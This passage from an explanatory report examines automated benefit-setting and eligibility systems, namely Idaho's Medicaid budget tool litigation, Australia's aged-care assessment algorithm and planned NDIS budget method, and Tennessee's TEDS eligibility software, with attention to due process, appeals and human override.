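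Department staff estimated that the tool gave inadequate budgets to 10% or 15% of people, or 360 to 540 of the programme's 3,600 participants. The department pointed out that the average participant spent less than their budget allowed. Winmill accepted that this could be true while hundreds of others still had too little. He also noted that 62% of budgets had gone up after reconsideration, when that process still existed. That figure probably covers only people who asked for a review. If so, it overstates the tool's general error rate, because people content with their budgets had no reason to ask.

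The department knew it needed to recalculate the tool every year but had not done so. It had never checked how many people received too little, or whether the tool was cutting budgets arbitrarily. Jean Christensen, a programme manager, testified that the department had always intended to test the tool but had stopped on legal advice because of the lawsuit.

Appeals were unlikely to make up for this. Christensen or one colleague reviewed each appeal first, and could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. Neither the legislature nor the department had defined that phrase, and the department gave no reasons when it denied an appeal. A hearing officer could then send the case back but could not change the budget. One hearing officer told a woman's guardian that if the department had entered the right information, the resulting figure had to stand.

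Many of the people affected could not have appealed alone. Penny Klossner, who coordinated services for people in the programme, testified that most of her clients could not read the notice, and that hearings usually took two to four hours after many hours of preparation. About 859 participants had no guardian and did not live with a close relative. When a lawyer asked how the department ensured that people without a willing helper could appeal, Christensen answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

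### Applying *Mathews v. Eldridge* to a formula

American courts decide how much protection due process requires using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a man's disability payments before giving him a full hearing. Courts weigh three things: the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

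In Idaho, the interest at stake was the care that let people live outside an institution. Two analysts would have cost the state a total of $131,600 a year, or about $37 for each of 3,600 people, while K.S. had lost $8,668 without explanation. The possible database would have cost much more, but Winmill thought the state had overestimated what the law required.

The risk of error depends on the appeals as well as the formula. Suppose a formula gives 540 of 3,600 people (15%) too little. If appeals correct nine in ten of those mistakes, 54 people still get too little, compared with 486 if appeals correct only one in ten. A state can therefore lawfully use an imperfect formula if it catches enough of the errors afterwards, and Winmill said he was not demanding perfection. But Idaho had an unreliable tool, had not tested it and had removed the human review that used to correct its errors.

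Winmill used the test to require written standards for "health and safety". He also applied it to the *Scales of Independent Behavior – Revised* (SIB-R), a commercial questionnaire that supplied some of the scores. Assessors rated people on tasks such as copying a circle or asking for food, then transferred the scores by hand from more than a dozen pages to worksheets. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The department let people look at their answers but not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing.

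The publisher had warned of lost sales and of people learning which answers to give. Winmill thought a court could deal with most of this by limiting how people used the material and giving them only the pages they needed. He found that the risk of an uncorrected mistake outweighed the remaining harm to the publisher.

Winmill also held that the budget tool violated due process because it was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property. This went further than the Arkansas ruling for Ethel Jacobs, which required the state to explain its results but left the formula in place. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair the Idaho tool, so instead of designing a fix himself, Winmill told the state to work out a plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers for improving the tool and testing it regularly.

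He did accept one of the state's main arguments for a capped budget. He rejected the plaintiffs' claim that budget limits on their programme were discriminatory in themselves, reasoning that every state benefit has limits. Idaho could cap what it spent on each person, but it had to calculate the caps competently and let people challenge them.

### The settlement

In June 2016 the court's *Declaratory Judgment* gave people in the programme the right to inspect and copy the budget methods, the software and the data behind them. The two sides then settled the main claims, and Winmill approved the agreement in January 2017. Its main terms, listed in National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*, required the state to develop a new budget model with the help of participants and an outside expert, define "health and safety" in writing, improve its notices,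 give people copies of their SIB-R booklets and make sure they had help with appeals.

Until the new model was ready, people could keep their earlier budgets if those were higher. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* describes the budget they could keep as the highest they have had since 1 July 2011. The department also agreed to train and pay people's service coordinators to help with appeals, work they previously had to do unpaid.

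The parties hoped to have the new system running by 2019. When it wasn't ready by then, Winmill set a deadline of June 2022, which the state also missed.

### The dispute over the Supports Intensity Scale

The state had chosen a new assessment, the *Supports Intensity Scale – Adult Version* (SIS-A), published by the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD). A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had compared it with two alternatives. The SIS-A measures what support a person needs, whereas the SIB-R measures what the person can do and expresses some results as an age. An assessor discusses 49 items with the person and rates each from 0 to 4 on the type of support, how often they need it and how long it takes in a day. The assessor and the person try to agree on each rating before moving on.

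The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023) explains how Idaho planned to use the ratings to set budgets. The state would replace its statistical formula with a table of typical services for each level of need and living arrangement, then multiply the hours in the table by the rate for each service. The hours are easier to challenge than a regression weight, because a family can argue that 20 hours of a service is too few, but officials still have to choose them.

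In late 2021 the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for people to have access to the assessors' scoring manual. The department was willing, but AAIDD refused. In early 2023 the state asked the court to rule that people had no right to the manual. It later said it had done so only to stop AAIDD from ending its contract with the state's assessment company. In April AAIDD gave notice that it would not renew the contract. The state withdrew its request, then revived it a month later while it tried to persuade AAIDD to reconsider. It said its new notices would already give every rating, the scoring key and the full budget calculation. It also warned that it could not use the SIS-A without AAIDD's permission, and that releasing the manual could undermine the assessment's validity.

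The plaintiffs wanted access to the manual only after an assessment, and only for people whose budgets had fallen and who signed a copyright notice. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale refused the state's request in August 2023. The manual lists what an assessor should consider when rating an item such as "interacting with community members". Without it, a person can see that they scored a 2 but can't show that they should have scored a 3. Dale suggested that independent assessors with access to the manual could help people appeal instead. She also noted that AAIDD sold the manual on its public website.

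Letting families read the manual only after the assessment does not fully resolve the worry about coaching, because the department reassesses people every year and families will remember what they read. But assessors also observe the person and read the records, and the families of people who have already lost money have the strongest reason to check the scoring. The question matters beyond Idaho because 20 other states and the District of Columbia were using the scale in 2023, according to the ACLU of Idaho.

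### Contempt and a new search

The state asked the court to reconsider Dale's decision and lost in March 2024. AAIDD would no longer work with Idaho, so the state had to restart its search for an assessment. In late 2024 Winmill appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps the parties carry out a settlement and reports to the judge. He chose Ruby Moore, who runs a disability rights organisation in Georgia.

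In March 2025 Winmill held the department in contempt for missing the 2022 deadline, though he called part of its defence a close call. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) clears the department of blame for choosing the SIS-A, because nobody had foreseen the dispute about the manual. The department said federal officials had told it to run the old and new assessments side by side for a time because Idaho had accepted extra federal money during the pandemic. Winmill faulted it for putting off the new system until that requirement ended in March 2024. He said it should have looked for money to run both, or asked him for more time. He ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring.

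The plaintiffs had also asked Winmill to suspend the old formula for anyone who didn't want it, and to let each person's approved care plan set their budget. The state replied that the change could raise costs and lead to waiting lists, and that its legislature would probably not approve it. Winmill refused the request, mainly because the change would take staff away from building the new system. After more than thirteen years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when supervising settlements that aim to reform whole departments.

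In March 2025, more than eight years after the settlement, the state was still using the old assessment tool, with the earlier, higher budgets as a safeguard. That September it held online meetings about how it would select a new tool, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

The delay has since become part of an argument about spending. According to a January 2026 account in the records of the Idaho Legislature (2026), the launch failed because the plaintiffs' lawyers raised new concerns in late spring 2022. That year, legislators had approved higher pay for agencies that help people with daily living, and some said they had meant the money to expand services and support the new budget tool. News From The States reports that House Bill 863 would take back part of those raises, cutting payments by $21.8 million in the next fiscal year. The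 bill's supporters say the agencies would still be paid 33% more than four years earlier.

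## Australia: care budgets that assessors cannot change

Australia pays for care at home through two national programmes, and which one a disabled person uses depends mostly on their age. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) is open to people who apply before they turn 65. Someone who becomes disabled later goes to the aged care system, whose main home care programme, Support at Home, began on 1 November 2025. On that date, an algorithm began making the final decision on each older person's level of funding. The government plans to calculate NDIS budgets by a fixed method too, from 1 April 2027.

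Idaho abolished the staff review that used to correct its formula. In Australia, staff still check a lot, and the dispute is about what they can do when they think the result is wrong.

### From the interview to a funding level

Assessors of older people use the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a long digital questionnaire with an algorithm attached. An assessor visits or phones the person, and the assessment can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs. Officials told a Senate inquiry that about 24% of assessments took place by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The assessor enters answers about the person's health, mobility and circumstances, and can add results from 11 clinical tools, such as memory tests and continence scales.

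Internal papers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom of information law, describe three layers in the algorithm:

1. what the person is able to do
2. how well the help they already have meets their needs
3. "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than others with similar abilities and similar help.

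The result is a funding level or a finding that the person is not eligible for ongoing home care. Support at Home opened with eight ongoing levels, worth roughly A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait for the money.

The first two layers are fixed rules, which anyone can read in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025. The third is harder to inspect because it uses regression equations that are not in the Rules. The Australian method therefore combines fixed rules, like Arkansas's system, with a statistical model, like Idaho's.

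The second layer also raises the question of unpaid help, as in the Michigan studies. If a daughter's help counts as meeting her father's needs, he could get a lower level than a man with the same abilities and no family nearby. That may be a defensible way to divide limited money, but it relies on her continuing to help.

Assessors can also type notes into free-text boxes, but the algorithm does not use them. Officials told the inquiry that the notes help the assessor write a support plan afterwards. For example, an assessor might note that a woman is up most nights with a husband who has dementia, which no question on the form covers. The note can affect how the plan arranges her care but not how much care it can pay for.

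### How assessors lost the override

The department began developing the tool in 2020. In a small 2022 trial overseen by Flinders University, assessors tried it on actors playing older people and could override its results. Officials told the inquiry that the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove that power. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the department had nevertheless promised assessors an override in its early guidance.

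The department was due to release an updated assessment manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the new system started. Its officials had talking points ready for phone calls to the organisations that employ assessors. An assessor who recommended ongoing home care "must" accept the level the tool produced.

Assessors could still use the software's override button, but only to recommend residential care or short-term programmes such as end-of-life care. Nobody could use it to move a person from level 3 to level 4. Assessors had to give a reason for each override, and the department planned to monitor how often each organisation used the button. Nurses in Arkansas had lost the equivalent power to change weekly care hours nine years earlier.

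After the assessor finishes, an official called an assessment delegate makes the formal decision. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what delegates were for if they couldn't change the result. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the department, replied that they checked that the assessor had filled in the tool properly. She also distinguished the assessor's decision from the algorithm's result, saying that the assessor decides to run the algorithm and to confirm that the answers accurately describe the person.

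So assessors can judge whether the answers are right, but the rules for turning those answers into a level of care are fixed. An assessor who thinks a woman needs level 5 when the tool gives her level 4 can either accept the result or go back and look for an answer to score higher. If only some assessors raise scores this way, people with the same needs will again get different levels, and those differences will be harder to find than overrides with written reasons.

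### What the trial data could support

The department's main argument for trusting the algorithm is that it rests on data from 22,002 assessments, which assessors carried out in a pilot that started in April 2023. The department asked the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data.

Taylor Fry's opinion was much narrower than the department's later use of the algorithm. The firm mainly considered whether the data was fit for building a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25. It thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine anyone's funding. The possibility that a human would still make the final decision was also an important part of its opinion. The review's scope did not include whether the system would perform well enough to do without that human.

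The reviewers found that fewer than 3% of assessments, or under 660, included the two incontinence scales or the depression scale. Assessors probably use these scales only with people who seem to need them, but that leaves few cases from which to learn how much extra help those people require.

Assessors also made very little use of the memory and thinking tests during the first half of the pilot, until the department reminded them. The pilot therefore gathered few results in that period from the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment, a culturally appropriate test for First Nations people. The department later prepared an answer in case it was asked whether assessors could override the algorithm for First Nations people. The answer was that they could not, but that they should consider culturally appropriate tools.

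Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* explains that experts looked at assessment answers and scored how much support each person would need. The algorithm's weights therefore did not come simply from past spending, as Idaho's did. Using expert scores avoids treating a shortage of care workers as a lack of need. But the algorithm imitates experts who worked from answers on a form, and the assessor who has met the person cannot correct it.

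Open Forum also argues that each of the 11 clinical tools has its own error rate and that the errors compound. If each tool were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, the chance that all 11 were right would be

0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57

This overstates the problem for most people. Assessors use only the tools that apply, and with three tools the figure would be 86%. Some errors also cancel out, and others are too small to change a funding level. According to Open Forum, no study has measured how well the assessments predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them, which is a more serious gap.

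Liao reports that a Senate hearing revealed the algorithm was never trialled before its launch, whereas the department points to the pilot and to more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed later changes. These accounts are compatible, because the department tested the questions on a large scale and used the answers to adjust the algorithm, which is different from testing the final version with binding results.

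### The argument from consistency

The government has a real problem with inconsistent assessments. Greg Pugh, the senior official responsible for home support, told the inquiry that under the old system people with similar clinical needs received "vastly different outcomes" depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20–25% of home care package approvals were at level four, the highest, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60%. Regional differences in health could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

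Pugh also pointed to $4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that assessors had given some people more than they needed. This evidence is weaker, because people may leave money unspent when no local agency has a worker available or when they are saving for a bad month.

But consistent funding can still be inadequate. If the algorithm's weights are too low for people with a particular condition, all of them will receive too little.

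Motor neurone disease, which causes progressive paralysis, sometimes within months, is the clearest example. Someone diagnosed at 64 can apply to the NDIS, but someone diagnosed at 66 gets an IAT assessment. In *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), MND Australia, the national organisation for people with the disease, called for an examination of the algorithm itself as well as the complaints about it. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority assessment pathway for people with the disease, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated the urgency of their cases. The pathway may help this group, which had an organisation to campaign for it, but people with rarer conditions are less likely to get their own.

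### Complaints and requests for review

Older people have 28 days after receiving a decision on their funding level to ask the department to review it. Liao counts 989 requests since November 2025, compared with 170 in all of the previous financial year. If the count ran to early June, requests rose from about 14 a month to about 141. If assessors kept to the previous year's pace, they completed around 117,000 assessments in those seven months, and fewer than one in a hundred led to a request.

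Few requests doesn't necessarily mean few mistakes, since many older people who are ill or confused will not write to a government department within 28 days. The outcomes are more informative. By early June the department had finalised 606 requests:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not specified | 65 |

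Of the decisions that the department either confirmed or changed on review, it changed 59%. As with Idaho's reconsiderations, this figure is a poor guide to the overall error rate because it covers only people who asked for a review. Reviewers work under the same criteria as everyone else, so most successful requests probably concerned wrong answers or misapplied rules.

HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) reports that even the tool's designers have called some of its results wrong. It also describes assessors who resigned rather than approve decisions they thought harmful, and a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during a ten-month wait that the algorithm had treated as acceptable. His case concerned the priority result, and a higher funding level would not have helped him while he waited.

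The department has tended to attribute mistakes to what assessors enter. According to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, the independent MP Monique Ryan replied that this missed the point. Bad answers do produce bad results, but the department can't fairly hold assessors responsible for mistakes in the algorithm's weights if it forbids them to correct a result.

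### Robodebt and the Ombudsman

Peter Willcocks, who sits on the government's aged care advisory panel, has compared the tool to Robodebt, the scheme that made Australians wary of automated government decisions. From 2016, Robodebt used annual tax records to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. The software spread her income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so she appeared to have earned $1,000 in each fortnight she was on benefits, when she had actually earned nothing. The government then demanded money back unless she could prove the figure was wrong.

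In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. A federal judge later put the unlawful debts at about $1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported on the scheme in 2023.

The comparison with Robodebt is only partly fair. Robodebt had no lawful basis, whereas the aged care algorithm applies criteria written into law, and the law also stops assessors from departing from them. They are more alike in how hard it is for an ordinary person to show that a calculation is wrong.

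The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry into the tool in April 2026. The Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners supported the inquiry and called human oversight, transparency and review essential (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026).

In a report on 26 October, the Ombudsman concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the department had also not followed two of the Robodebt commission's recommendations. One called for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to monitor and audit these decisions.

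The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, a departmental official had written in an internal email that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. The official was right about the mathematics, because a specialist with the regression equations can work out exactly how they produce a result. But the equations were not in the Rules, so outsiders could not do this. On 6 October 2026, shortly before the report came out, the department published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman approved but could not yet tell whether independent specialists could use it to recalculate a person's result.

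The Ombudsman's findings concern openness and the lack of any power to correct a result, so they would hold even if the algorithm were usually right. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. MND Australia had wanted the algorithm itself examined, and that still had to be done.

### The override bill and the escalation pathway

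Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health and aged care spokesperson, introduced a bill that would let qualified assessors change the algorithm's result on clinical grounds. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who thought the result was wrong could have a new assessment. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026, with only the governing Labor party voting against it.

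Sam Rae, the aged care minister, said the bill would cost "in the order of $6 to $11 billion" and would lengthen waits for care by around five months. Egan calls both claims unsubstantiated. The longer wait is at least plausible, because the bill would bring people back for new assessments. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* puts the queue in October 2025 at about 113,150 people, with an average wait of 53.5 days.

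The estimate that an override could cost billions implies that assessors would use it to raise a great many funding levels. The government might see this as a return to overly generous assessors, while the bill's supporters would see it as a sign that the algorithm gives many people less than a trained professional thinks they need. Open Forum similarly argues that the algorithm may systematically set funding lower than experts would have. No published evidence settles which explanation is right.

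The government preferred to add ways to return or escalate difficult cases. In June it let delegates return a completed assessment to the assessor if they found errors. On the day of the Senate vote, Rae promised legislation that would let a delegate escalate a case to the System Governor (the head of the department), who could then use their own discretion. Rae expected this to affect only a "small number of people" whose needs the tool didn't neatly capture.

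The escalation pathway that followed gives assessors less than that. Liao explains that in complex cases assessors can revise the answers they enter, but the algorithm still sets the funding level. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps older people use the system, called the pathway "a sensible approach" but wanted independent advocates involved and the appeal routes clarified.

| Who | What they can do about a funding level |
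|---|---|
| Assessor | Correct the answers and run the algorithm again |
| Delegate | Check the answers and return the assessment if there are errors |
| System Governor, under Rae's July promise | Use discretion in an escalated case |
| Assessor, under Ruston's bill | Vary the result on clinical grounds |

The Ombudsman recommended that delegates be able to substitute their own decision if a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to start in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year.

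Ruston's bill still needed to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, and in late October assessors had no power to replace a result. A Senate committee then called for immediate changes to the law to give them that power, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). If the January route follows Rae's description, at least one person will be able to set a different sum. But officials at the top of a department can handle only a limited number of cases, and an older person will first need a delegate willing to escalate theirs.

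### The new NDIS budget method

Under the NDIS, planners at the National Disability Insurance Agency have mostly decided which supports are "reasonable and necessary" for each person. Participants often supply reports from therapists and doctors as evidence. From April 2027, the agency plans to replace much of this process with a standard assessment and a calculation.

A trained assessor will interview the person using version 6 of the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs (I-CAN), which rates how often and how much support the person needs in different areas of daily life. The assessment leads to a report on those needs. A method set out in legal rules then uses the information to calculate a budget, and agency staff approve the plan.

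I-CAN therefore doesn't set anyone's budget. Researchers have published tests of earlier versions, but even an excellent measure of support needs can lead to bad budgets if the budget method assigns too little money to the scores. Suppose the interview correctly finds that one man needs twice as much support as another. A method could give them $20,000 and $40,000, or $50,000 and $100,000, and the interview can't show which pair is right. To find out, the agency would have to compare the calculated budgets with what it costs to meet people's needs.

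Weisenberger's *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* (September 2026) reported that the funding algorithm had not yet been validated and did not yet have approval from the Therapeutic Goods Administration, Australia's medical device regulator. The rules were also unfinished, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Reforms Consultation Hub* (2026) lists updated planning rules among the subjects for public consultation in 2026. Disabled people could therefore comment before the method took effect, but they could not yet check how it would affect their own budgets.

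Parliament passed a wider law on the NDIS on 19 August 2026, three months after the government introduced it. The government cites rapidly rising costs and "plan inflation" among its reasons for reform, and one of its four aims is to slow the increases. *Changes to support budgets from 1 October* (NDIS, 2026) announced that some budgets would fall over the following twelve months. Those reductions began well before the new method was due to start, so participants can recognise them as cuts. If budgets fall again in 2027, participants will find it harder to tell whether the assessor found less need or the government chose a less generous method.

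### Approving a plan and deciding a budget

The agency says that trained staff will approve every plan. According to news reports about internal briefings, those staff will not be able to change the budget. Both can be true, because staff who can only sign the figure or return the assessment for correction are approving the budget without deciding it. To decide it, they would have to be able to choose a different figure for the same person and evidence.

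The agency's own fact sheet supports this reading. It describes reviewers checking the assessment and whether staff applied the rules correctly. A careful reviewer could catch mistakes like the wrong software classification that led to Ethel Jacobs losing her hours in Arkansas. But neither check covers whether the final sum is enough for the person to live on.

The same limit would affect appeals. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal can normally look at the facts afresh and make the decision it thinks the agency should have made, but it has to follow the law, including valid rules made under an Act. Imagine a woman who receives a budget of $60,000 and whose care really costs $75,000:

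| Why her budget is too low | What a review of the assessment and the rules could do |
|---|---|
| The assessor rated her need for help with eating too low | Correct the rating, or have her assessed again, and recalculate |
| The agency applied the wrong rule to her living situation | Apply the right rule and recalculate |
| No question covers her unusual need | Nothing, unless the rules allow an exception |
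| Every answer is right, but the method allows too little money | Nothing |

In the last two cases, she would have to persuade the government to change the rules or convince a court that they were unlawful. A court could strike down a rule for going beyond what the Act allows, but not just for being ungenerous. Before the change, she could argue directly that a particular support was reasonable and necessary for her.

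The government's reasons for changing the NDIS are similar to its reasons in aged care. Planners can reach different decisions about people with similar disabilities. Therapists' reports cost money, so people who can afford better evidence may get better plans. Disagreements over plans also take a lot of time. A free interview that asks everyone the same questions would reduce the advantage of people who can pay. It would probably also reduce disputes, partly because there would be less that people could dispute.

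In 2021 the previous government abandoned a similar plan, called "independent assessments", after disability organisations and the state governments objected. It would also have used standard tools to set budgets, and Bruce Bonyhady, the agency's first chair, called it "robo-planning". Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that many people have the same worry about the current plan. They fear that a method designed around typical cases will fail people whose disabilities are rare, change from week to week or interact in unusual ways. For these people, a specialist's report may be the only document that explains why they need more help than their scores suggest.

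This objection doesn't rule out a standard interview. The agency could keep I-CAN and the budget method, and let an official add money, with written reasons, for needs that the method misses. It could also use the records of those additions to see where the method was failing. Budgets would be somewhat less consistent, and the government would have to watch whether officials in one state made far more additions than those in another.

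From 10 December 2026, a change to the Privacy Act will require government agencies and many businesses to describe in their privacy policies how they use computer programs in decisions that could significantly affect people's rights or interests. They must list the kinds of decisions involved and the kinds of personal information the programs use. The duty covers decisions that a program makes alone and those where it does something substantially and directly related to a human's decision, so the aged care tool and the NDIS method won't be exempt just because an official signs the decision. But an agency can comply without publishing its formula, explaining any one person's budget or letting anyone change that budget.

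## Tennessee's eligibility system and what the ADA requires

The systems in Arkansas, Idaho and Australia set how much care a person could get. Tennessee's software determines whether people keep Medicaid, so one mistake can end someone's coverage for medicines, hospital treatment and home nursing at once. In 2024 a federal judge found that such mistakes had violated the ADA and the rights to notice and a hearing that were also at issue in Arkansas and Idaho.

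TennCare, the state's Medicaid programme, covers about 1.7 million people. In 2020, 35 children and adults sued over lost coverage in the case now called *A.M.C. v. Smith*. They alleged that flaws in the process had caused around 250,000 children to lose coverage because of paperwork, WKMS (2024) reported. Judge Waverly Crenshaw of the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee held a five-day trial in November 2023 and set out his findings in a *Memorandum Opinion* dated 26 August 2024.

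### How the software renews or ends coverage

The consultancy Deloitte designed and built the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS), which the state launched in full on 30 May 2019. The older systems could not make decisions automatically. TEDS applies fixed rules to data from state and federal agencies, and can approve a person overnight without anyone looking at the case. The caseload is a good reason to automate, since before the pandemic TennCare handled about 100,000 annual renewals a month, plus 200,000 checks on people whose circumstances had changed.

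At renewal, TEDS checks for data showing that the person still qualifies and renews their coverage if it finds any. Otherwise, TennCare mails the person a form, may ask for more proof, and ends coverage if the answers don't arrive or don't meet the rules. Someone whose data is missing can therefore lose coverage even if their circumstances haven't changed.

### The three groups the software missed

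Anyone in Tennessee who receives Supplemental Security Income (SSI) gets TennCare automatically. The trouble starts when a person moves from SSI to ordinary Social Security, because the new benefit can put their income over the limit. Medicaid has three eligibility groups that protect people from losing coverage this way:

- Disabled Adult Children became disabled before they were 22 and lost SSI because they started to receive Social Security through a parent who had died or retired, or because their benefit rose. TennCare ignores their Social Security income.
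- The Pickle group, named after an amendment to federal law, once received SSI and Social Security in the same month. They would still qualify for SSI without the cost-of-living increases they have had since losing it.
- Some disabled widows and widowers aged 50 to 65 lost SSI because of their widow's or widower's benefit.

The choice of eligibility group can determine whether someone qualifies. For example, a man might receive $1,300 a month through his late father's record, including $250 in cost-of-living increases since he lost SSI, when the income limit is $914.

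| | As a Disabled Adult Child | In the Pickle group |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security income | $1,300 | $1,300 |
| Amount ignored | $1,300 | $250 |
| Income counted | $0 | $1,050 |
| Result | Keeps TennCare | Loses TennCare |

Michael Hill qualified as a Disabled Adult Child, but when TennCare moved his records into TEDS in January 2019, the software put him in the Pickle group. It then disregarded too little of his income and started to end his coverage. TEDS should have found that he still qualified as a Disabled Adult Child, but TennCare had not properly loaded the markers that identify Disabled Adult Children and widowed people. For several months, TEDS also did not consistently load the data that should trigger a check for the Pickle group.

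The software even missed people who were still on SSI. Carlissa Caudill has severe lung disease and a crushed hip. TennCare's form had no question about SSI, so she answered "no" to all but one of its questions and wrote her illnesses in the margin. She lost her coverage in September 2019, and TennCare then rejected two new applications. In November, after her lawyers at the Tennessee Justice Center wrote to point out her SSI, TennCare confirmed the payments and backdated her coverage. By then Caudill had avoided treatment for two months because she couldn't afford it.

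TennCare knew about these faults and was slow to fix them. In 2020, by Crenshaw's account more than a year after the launch, it began asking the Social Security Administration to confirm that a person's SSI had really stopped. It did not load the markers for Disabled Adult Children and widowed people properly until April 2023, almost four years after the launch. It added questions about past SSI to its forms that September. A federal ban on most Medicaid terminations limited the damage between March 2020 and April 2023 and gave TennCare three years to make repairs before renewals restarted.

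Better data did not prevent every mistake. In May 2023 an employee looked for Patrick Guyton's marker in the usual place, didn't find it and wrongly concluded that he was in a different group. A call-centre worker told his mother to explain his eligibility in the margin of a form that had no question about it. She did so and sent supporting documents, but TennCare still issued a notice ending his coverage. He kept his coverage while she appealed, and TennCare later admitted its mistake.

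Crenshaw gave no total for disabled people wrongly removed, but many of the state's decisions did not stand on appeal. Between March 2019 and October 2022, people filed 88,604 timely appeals about terminations and renewals, and TennCare resolved 84% of them in the person's favour without a hearing. Few appeals succeeded in Arkansas, where the mistakes were inside the formula, but appeals in Tennessee were often about facts that staff could check. Like the review figures from Idaho and Australia, the 84% isn't an error rate, and some of these people probably just supplied missing paperwork.

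### Why disabled people could not rely on getting help

TennCare's civil rights office was responsible for disability law across the programme and more than 50 contractors. Until three days before the trial, its only employee was its director, Talley Olson. She alone decided on requests for reasonable modifications, which the courts often call reasonable accommodations, and she had no written policy for these decisions.

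Olson had granted no requests connected with renewals since at least 2020. She believed nobody had ever made a "true" request, meaning one to change or waive a rule. She classed extra time or a referral for help at home as "mitigating measures", which the call centre could provide without her. The contractor that ran the call centre thought its workers could only read a notice aloud or speak louder, and that anything more had to go to Olson.

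TEDS had no field for recording a person's disability-related requests or any help a worker had agreed to give, although TennCare could have added one. If one worker allowed extra time, the next might not know and could apply the original deadline.

Faith Grace has seizures and strokes, rarely leaves home and often cannot collect her post. In June 2023 she asked TennCare to phone or email her when it needed information and to accept her documents by email. A worker told her that TennCare didn't accept emailed documents, and Olson replied by post. In August Grace lost help with her Medicare premiums. She got it back, including for the period she had missed, when her documents were submitted on the last day of a 90-day grace period. TennCare's termination notices had not mentioned the grace period.

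After his lawyers intervened, a local agency visited William Monroe, who has had both legs amputated and has little use of his hands. But in April and May 2023, the agencies responsible for such visits helped only seven TennCare members in person with renewals.

### What the judge found under each law

Fifteen questions went to trial, and on Crenshaw's reasoning the plaintiffs won nine. The Medicaid Act, the constitutional guarantee of due process and the ADA covered different parts of the case:

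| What TennCare did | Medicaid Act | Due process | ADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to consider disability-related groups | – | – | Violation |
| Cited 95 pages of rules as the legal basis for a decision | Violation | Violation | – |
| Left the exception for late appeals out of its notices | Claim abandoned | Violation | – |
| Left out the 90-day grace period | Claim abandoned | Violation | – |
| Closed appeals that raised no "valid factual dispute" | Violation | Violation | – |
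| Refused late appeals from people who said they never got the notice | No violation | Violation | – |
| Ran a weak system for reasonable modifications | – | – | No violation on the question tried |
| Gave little help in person | – | – | Not proved |

More than 179,000 people received a notice with the 95-page citation. TennCare knew by August 2019 that it had to cite a specific rule, but did not do so until December 2022. It also told people in the notices that it had considered them for different kinds of coverage. Crenshaw called this untrue because TEDS could not reliably check whether people qualified for some of them.

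The "valid factual dispute" policy let TennCare lawyers close an appeal before a hearing if they thought it raised no mistake that would change the outcome. Samantha Turner told a worker that if she, her husband and one child qualified, her other two children should too. A defect in TEDS had caused their denials, but TennCare closed both appeals without a hearing. TennCare had told the family to explain what mistake it had made, but they could hardly have known about the defect.

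The state mainly argued that TEDS was designed to test every category, and that bad data, workers' mistakes and isolated defects had caused the wrong results. It cited its quality checks and noted that TennCare had members in every category. Crenshaw replied that the agency "cannot divorce itself from TEDS or its workers". The software's correct rule did not help Hill because the software lacked the data to apply it.

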